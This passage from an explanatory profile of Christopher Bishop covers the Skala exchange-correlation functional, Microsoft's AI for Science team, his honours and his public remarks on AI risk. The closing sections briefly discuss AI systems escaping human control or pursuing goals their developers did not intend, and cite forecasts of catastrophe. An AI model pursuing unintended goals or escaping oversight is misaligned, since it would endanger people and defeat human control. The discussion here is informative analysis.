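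In the 2024 keynote he stressed building known physics into the network. Rotating a molecule changes the coordinates of all its atoms but not its energy. Building this rule into the network's structure makes it hold for every molecule, including those far from the training data. Bishop and his colleagues had done something similar on COMPASS when they divided the magnetic signals by the plasma current. Such rules narrow the possible answers but don't determine which is right, and Bishop wants laboratory experiments to remain the final check.

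### Skala

Skala, the team's work on DFT, takes a different approach to the problem. Its network learns one missing term in a calculation, and established physics supplies the rest. Bishop, Rianne van den Berg, Jan Hermann and Paola Gori-Giorgi announced it on 18 June 2025 in Microsoft Research's *Breaking bonds, breaking ground*.

Electrons hold a molecule's atoms together, and their energy determines whether a reaction will happen or a drug will bind to its target. Schrödinger's equation gives this energy, but the cost of solving it grows exponentially with the number of electrons. DFT avoids this by working with the electron density ρ, which is how much electron there is at each point in space:

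E[ρ] = known terms + E_xc[ρ]

The last term is the exchange-correlation functional, a rule that takes the whole density and returns one number. It accounts for quantum effects between electrons. Walter Kohn, who helped create DFT in the 1960s, proved that one functional is correct for all molecules and materials, but nobody knows its formula. Researchers have written hundreds of approximations by hand. Chemists want errors below about 1 kcal/mol, a threshold known as chemical accuracy, but according to Microsoft Research the errors of these approximations are typically 3 to 30 times larger.

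More accurate calculations have usually required more computing. Semi-local functionals calculate the energy at each point from the density and related quantities at that point, and the computing time grows as the cube of the molecule's size. Hybrid functionals add information from the electrons' wavefunctions. They are generally more accurate, but their computing time grows as the fourth power, so doubling the molecule's size makes the calculation take 16 times as long instead of 8.

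Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, set out to match hybrid accuracy at semi-local cost. Skala has the form

E_xc = −(3/4)(6/π)^(1/3) ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f(r) dr

where ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of electrons with each of the two spins. If f were 1 everywhere, this would be the exchange energy of a gas with uniform density, a standard starting point in DFT. The neural network supplies f. It takes the cheap semi-local quantities at each point of a grid and then passes information between each point and a coarser set of points around the atom. The value of f at one place can therefore depend on the density somewhere else, which is true of the exact functional. Skala has only 385,217 adjustable numbers, and about 54,000 of them handle this exchange of information. Versions trained without that part had roughly twice the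 error.

The training data had to come from the computationally demanding calculations that DFT is used to avoid. These are feasible for small molecules, and a specialist in them, Amir Karton of the University of New England in Australia, worked with the team to run them at scale on Microsoft's computers. The first version of Skala learned from about 150,000 energy differences and the current one, Skala-1.1, from about 400,000. The largest group is atomisation energies, the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Microsoft has released 76,879 of these, according to Microsoft Research's *Density Functional Theory*. To make the tests fair, Luise and colleagues removed from the training set every molecule of more than two atoms that had the same pattern of bonds as a molecule in either of their two main test sets.

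Training had two stages because DFT runs in a loop. The program guesses a density, uses the functional to improve it, and repeats until the density stops changing. An untrained network would lead this loop to wrong densities, and running the loop for every example would be too slow. The team therefore trained Skala first on fixed densities from B3LYP, an older functional, with the accurate energies as targets. A short second stage used densities that Skala itself produced in the loop. The network could have reached the right energy from a wrong density if two errors cancelled out, so Luise and colleagues compared dipole moments, which depend on how charge is spread over a molecule, with accurate values for 151 structures. Once the loop was stable, the energies and densities improved together.

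The broadest test was GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of chemical problems that is the usual benchmark in the field:

| Functional | Type | Weighted average error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| revPBE | Semi-local | 8.35 |
| r²SCAN | Semi-local | 7.25 |
| B97M-V | Semi-local | 5.56 |
| B3LYP | Hybrid | 6.38 |
| M06-2X | Hybrid | 4.83 |
| ωB97X-V | Hybrid | 3.96 |
| ωB97M-V | Hybrid | 3.23 |
| Skala-1.1 | Learned, at semi-local cost | 2.80 |

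Skala was the most accurate of the eight on 32 of the 55 sets. Luise and colleagues excluded local hybrids from the comparison because these require more computation and have limited use. They also noted that the family's machine-learned members had been trained on parts of GMTKN55. One recent member, which like Skala contains a neural network, has a reported error of 2.47.

On a second benchmark, W4-17, Skala's average error for atomisation energies was 0.92 kcal/mol on the 183 molecules with simpler electronic structure and 1.23 on all 200. It has therefore reached chemical accuracy for one property of one class of small molecules. The first version's error on those 183 was slightly lower, at 0.85, but the new version covers much more chemistry.

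On a graphics processor, Skala took at most 30% longer than r²SCAN, and hybrids took 3 to 6 times as long as Skala. These timings cover only the exchange-correlation step, so the differences would be smaller in a complete calculation if other steps took up much of the time.

Skala also had trouble outside its training data. When the team trained it only on molecules at rest and along reaction paths, it was mediocre at predicting molecular shapes. The team knew what data was missing and could compute it, so they added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, and Skala then matched or beat the best hybrids.

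Skala still has gaps. Its error was 8.16 kcal/mol on the relative energies of different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, compared with 2.40 for B3LYP. It does not learn dispersion, the weak attraction between molecules at a distance, and relies on an older hand-made correction. Its training included only minimal data on transition metals, taken from single atoms, though it did about as well on them as established functionals in a few early tests. Molecules with strongly correlated electrons are even harder, because accurate reference data are difficult to produce in quantity.

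Luise and colleagues argue that Skala's failures are mild, because the known terms supply most of the energy and its worst results are as good as those of ordinary semi-local DFT. The benchmark mostly supports this. On the carbon problem, Skala's error was within the range of the three semi-local functionals. On weakly bound compounds of heavy elements with hydrogen, its error was a little larger than all three, at 0.36 against 0.23 to 0.29.

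Chemists also need Skala in the programs they already use. Many of these programs call a standard library that treats each grid point separately, so it cannot support Skala, which passes information between points. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) describes a way around this limitation for molecules in CP2K, a widely used simulation program. A month later, *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extended the work to condensed phases, such as liquids and solids.

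### Other models, and who made them

MatterGen is a diffusion model that proposes new materials with properties the user asks for, such as a particular magnetic density. BioEmu generates the range of shapes a protein moves between. Aurora was trained on varied weather and climate data to forecast the atmosphere, and researchers can adapt it to problems with less data, such as air pollution.

Some of the team's work does not use the fifth paradigm. For example, TamGen, which designs drug molecules, learned from a database of known molecules written as strings of characters, much as a language model learns from text. It also takes as input the shape of the protein pocket where the drug should bind and a starting molecule to improve. The Global Health Drug Discovery Institute, a partner of Microsoft, synthesized several of the molecules TamGen designed for a protein in the tuberculosis bacterium.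 The best bound more than 100 times as strongly as the starting molecule. It was still far from being a medicine and had not yet reached preclinical trials.

Bishop's role was mostly to found and direct the team. He persuaded Microsoft to set it up, steered it towards molecules and explained its work in public. He is one of the Skala paper's 28 authors. Five others are joint first authors who contributed equally, and the three who announced Skala with him are the contacts for questions about it. The technical credit belongs mainly to these researchers and their colleagues, just as the technical credit for TrueSkill belongs mainly to others.

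### Who leads the team now

Bonnie Kruft leads AI for Science as its managing director. She was Bishop's deputy in 2022, according to Microsoft Research's *The fifth paradigm of scientific discovery* (2022). According to Microsoft Research's *Bonnie Kruft*, she used DFT in her quantum chemistry doctorate and ran data and AI for research and development at the drug company AstraZeneca before joining Microsoft.

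Microsoft has not said publicly exactly when Kruft took over, or why. Microsoft Research still called Bishop director in its review of 2025. The team's own page, last updated on 16 December 2025, names Kruft as its only leader and lists Bishop among the researchers in the UK. In 2026 Microsoft described him as a Technical Fellow and the team's founder, and said he oversees "a global portfolio of research" in machine learning for the natural sciences. He seems to have kept a senior role without running the team.

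The leadership above the team also changed. GeekWire reported that in early 2026 Igor Tsyganskiy took over Microsoft Research from Peter Lee, who became president of a unit called Microsoft Science. That autumn Lee announced he was leaving Microsoft after 16 years, and he plans to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*).

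## What public roles and honours has he held, and what has he said about AI's risks?

Bishop has spent much of his career explaining computing to the public, and he advised the British government for a few years from 2019. His best-known remarks on the risks of AI date from 2016, when he was running Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory.

### The Christmas Lectures

In 2008 Bishop gave the 180th series of Christmas Lectures at the Royal Institution, a London organisation that promotes science to the public. Michael Faraday established the lectures for young people in 1825, and Bishop watched them every year as a child. According to The Engineer, giving them was the proudest moment of his career.

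In *Hi-tech trek*, Bishop (2008) explained the modern computer over five lectures. In the first, he described the microprocessor, a chip made of tiny switches called transistors. Engineers had learned to fit billions of them into the area of a postage stamp, which made chips cheaper and faster. The second lecture was about the computers people rarely notice. Factories made more computers each year than there were people in the world, and fewer than 1% were desktops or laptops. Very few of the others had a mouse or keyboard, so he demonstrated touch screens and other ways to control them. He then covered software, which can turn the same hardware into a phone or a music player. In the fourth lecture, he showed how information crosses the internet and how encryption protects it from eavesdroppers.

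The last lecture was about artificial intelligence. Bishop explained that computers had made impressive progress at recognising handwriting and searching the web by learning from examples, the approach he used in his own research, but he stressed that they still had far to go. According to the University of Oxford's *Royal Institution Christmas Lectures 2008 and OUCL Strachey Lecture in Computer Science* (2008), he argued that a three-year-old could beat a supercomputer at many tasks, such as jigsaw puzzles. The television channel Five showed the lectures on consecutive evenings from 29 December.

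The Royal Institution elected Bishop a vice-president in 2010. *Professor Christopher Bishop*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists the post alongside his job as laboratory director, so he still held it in 2015 or later. Microsoft's current biography mentions the lectures but not the vice-presidency, so he has probably given it up. The date he left the post does not appear to be public.

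In 2011 he complained to The Engineer that schools taught children how to use technology but very little computer science. He thought its principles were far more valuable because they would still apply in 30 or 40 years, when the technology would have changed completely.

### Fellowships and prizes

Three national academies have elected Bishop a Fellow, an honour that existing Fellows give for distinguished work. The first was the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2004, which elected 37 new Fellows that July, according to the University of Glasgow's *Two Glasgow fellows join the Royal Academy of Engineering* (2004). The Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, followed in 2007. Announcing that election, the University of Edinburgh said he was also a Fellow of the British Computer Society and had an honorary doctorate from Oxford Brookes University.

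The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of science, elected Bishop a Fellow in 2017. The Society's *Professor Christopher Bishop FREng FRS* describes him as the author of "two leading machine learning text books" and mentions applications "ranging from signal processing to healthcare". It also calls him a keen advocate of public engagement and does not single out any one discovery. In Microsoft's *Chris Bishop elected as a Fellow of the Royal Society*, he called the election "a pinnacle of my career" and saw it partly as recognition for his field. He was already helping the Society explain machine learning to the public.

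Most of his other honours are for explaining science to the public. In 2009 he received the University of Edinburgh's Tam Dalyell Prize, which rewards people who engage the public with science. In 2010 he gave the Turing Lecture, an annual talk by a leading figure invited by two British professional bodies, one for computing and one for engineering. The Royal Academy of Engineering gave him its Rooke Medal in 2011 for "public promotion of engineering and science", according to The Engineer.

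### Advising the government

In May 2019 the UK government named Bishop a founding member of the AI Council, a committee of experts from business, universities and public bodies. The council's purpose was to help the British AI industry grow and to promote the ethical use of AI, according to the government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*. Other founding members included Bishop's former student Neil Lawrence and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

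The Council focused on skills, safe and legal data sharing, and public understanding of AI. According to the UK government's *AI Council*, the work on public understanding included "tackling negative perceptions" to increase business and societal confidence in the technology. Bishop had publicly worried about negative perceptions three years earlier. Members spoke for themselves, not their employers, although Bishop's employer had a large commercial interest in AI.

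The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. Bishop had left by then, since he is not on the final list of members. In a closing statement, also titled *AI Council*, the UK government credited the Council with a key role in the National AI Strategy and in a white paper on AI regulation. The Council gave its advice collectively, so it is unclear how much came from Bishop.

In 2019 he was also appointed to the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology. It is the government's highest-level advisory body on these subjects, according to the UK government's *New Co-Chair of the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology*. He no longer serves on it, and the council's *Membership* does not list him. Terms usually last three years, according to the council's *CST ways of working*.

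He had probably left the Council for Science and Technology by March 2023. The change log in the *CST register of members' interests* (2023) shows that the Council removed outgoing members on 8 March 2023, but doesn't name them. The log does name people who left later, and Bishop is not among them.

The Council for Science and Technology does not appear to have published any advice devoted to AI while he was a member. Its letter to the Prime Minister on the subject, *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence* (2016), came out before he joined. In April 2021 its work programme covered regional inequality, health and social care, innovation, and Britain's position in world science. In a letter that June, *The UK as a science and technology superpower*, the Council called for at least 50% more investment in science, engineering and technology, with the share from business rising from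 55% to 75%. The programme in the UK government's *New members appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* (March 2023) included engineering biology and space but still had no item on AI.

### What he said in 2016

In April 2016, ahead of a Royal Society discussion of machine learning, Bishop talked to the Guardian about fears of AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking had said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had called AI probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. *AI expert* (Gorey, 2016), an article on the Irish news site Silicon Republic, reported that Bishop completely disagreed with them. He said that "we are in control" for the moment, and thought that an AI based on the technology of the time was at least decades away from becoming sentient and escaping human control.

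He worried more about the effect of the fear itself. If people concentrated on the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films, he said, "we may end up throwing the baby out with the bathwater". The science news site IFLScience gave driverless cars and more efficient manufacturing as examples of what society could lose.

Bishop did see some risks, and thought harmful bias was a likely one. A system that learns from examples can also learn the prejudices in them. IFLScience pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had recently picked up abusive language from its users.

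Later events have given little support to his warning about fear. In the 2023 Microsoft Research podcast, Bishop said the field had "exploded" over the previous decade in people, investment and start-ups. Hawking's and Musk's warnings had not stopped that growth. Stronger public fear might still have slowed some uses of AI, such as in medicine, but Bishop gave no example of a benefit already lost.

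A little earlier, at the start of 2016, Bishop had suggested to Cambridge News that Hawking was "looking far into the future", and added that he himself found it very difficult to predict technology even 10 years ahead. If so, it is also hard to be confident in his forecast that a dangerous AI is several decades away.

### The 2015 open letter

According to Gorey, Bishop signed an open letter on AI in January 2015, as did Hawking and Musk. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the letter. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Eric Horvitz, another research director at Microsoft.

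The evidence for Bishop's signature is press coverage. If the journalists took his name from the published list, the signature had already passed some checks. The Future of Life Institute (2016) says that it verifies every published signature by email and that a member of its vetting team reviews each one.

The letter called for research, although Gorey described it as a demand for greater regulation, prompted by fears of AI running amok. Signing such a demand would have weakened a signatory's criticism of Hawking and Musk a year later. The letter said that work on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that researchers could start on it immediately. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* quotes the aim of learning "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls".

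Bishop could agree with all of that and still reject the predictions that Hawking and Musk had made elsewhere. People could sign the letter without thinking that catastrophe was likely or near. Someone who expected only biased or unreliable systems would have had enough reason to sign.

He also told the Guardian that AI should not develop without any regulation. "Any very powerful, very generic technology will carry with it some risks," he said, citing the saying that with great power comes great responsibility. Gorey does not report which rules Bishop had in mind or who should enforce them.

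### Interviews since GPT-4

By the end of 2023 Bishop was much more impressed by what AI could do. He told Microsoft Research that he had been given access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 while it was still secret. At first he thought it was a parlour trick, but then it would produce something that seemed to show real understanding, and he would wonder whether he had imagined it and try again. He compared the experience to the five stages of grief. After 35 years in the field, he felt he had seen "the first sparks, the first hints, of real machine intelligence".

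Two of his other remarks in that podcast are relevant to safety, although neither he nor the host, Ashley Llorens, raised the subject. One was that language models gain qualitatively new abilities with each tenfold increase in scale, which Bishop found "super interesting". This also means that developers may not know beforehand what a larger model can do, including what harm it could cause.

The other was more reassuring. He said researchers have "perfect diagnostics" for a neural network because they can see exactly what each unit is doing at every moment. Seeing this activity does not by itself show why a large model gave a particular answer, or whether it will behave the same way in a new situation.

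He discussed similar questions in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Chris Bishop's NEW Deep Learning Textbook!* (2024), an 83-minute interview. Its sections include the creativity of language models, the inscrutability of neural networks and "Sparks of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. None of the section titles mentions risk, safety or regulation.

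In a March 2025 interview in *The Deep View*, Krietzberg asked Bishop whether AGI was worth pursuing, and mentioned its safety risks as one point of debate. Bishop replied that human ability has many separate dimensions, and that machines have long been better at some of them, such as adding up columns of numbers, while people are still better at others. He thought AGI, "whatever it means", probably meant covering many of these dimensions at once. For science, he was most interested in reasoning and coming up with ideas. He expected AI to speed up the whole cycle of forming, testing and revising hypotheses, while people moved up to directing the work.

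Krietzberg also asked whether scientists would lose skills as AI took over parts of their work. Bishop agreed that some skills would disappear and thought this was mostly good. Chemists once sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth, he said, and nobody regrets that laboratories banned it. He hoped that robots would do more of the routine work so that chemists could design molecules. But pipetting by mouth involved no judgement, and Krietzberg was asking about the automation of thought. A chemist who rarely runs experiments may find it harder to notice when an AI's suggestion is wrong.

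Asked about AI's energy use, Bishop gave his usual argument for emulators, that repeated use makes up for the energy they initially require. He added that scientific knowledge stays useful permanently. When Krietzberg asked whether Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, might make things up as chatbots do, Bishop explained how much the two technologies have in common but did not say whether they share this fault.

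Bishop said that any medicine a person is going to swallow has to meet very high standards, and that clinical trials remain "critically important" however quickly AI can find a promising molecule. He hoped that better candidates would mean fewer failures in trials.

### Was "decades" too long?

"Decades at a minimum" from 2016 means 2036 at the earliest, and some people who work on AI safety now see a serious chance of catastrophe before then. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He judged current models to be low-risk, so his estimate mainly concerns future systems.

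This is one person's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against. Even if it is right, Bishop's forecast could still come true, because humanity would probably survive the decade at a risk only a little above 10%. But Bishop used the forecast to argue that people were paying too much attention to the end of humanity, and a one-in-ten chance of extinction would justify a lot of attention.

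His emphasis on sentience is also open to question. A very capable AI system could do great harm if it pursued a goal its developers had not intended, whether or not it was conscious. Evidence that machines are far from sentient is therefore little help in judging how soon they could escape control.

Other current forecasts are closer to Bishop's. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. Both dates are more than 30 years after Bishop spoke. However, these forecasts concern ability at work, and AI might become dangerous before it can do all these jobs, or remain under control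 afterwards.

Bishop could also point out that he was talking about the technology of 2016, a year before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-4. Read that way, his forecast may have been right, but it was less reassuring than it seemed, because the technology was likely to change well within the decades he had in mind.

He does not appear to have made this defence, or to have given a new date or a probability of his own. He also does not seem to have spoken publicly about AI risk in 2026. The closest he has come to a reply is his remark in the 2023 podcast that "we have quite a way to go" before machines match the human brain.
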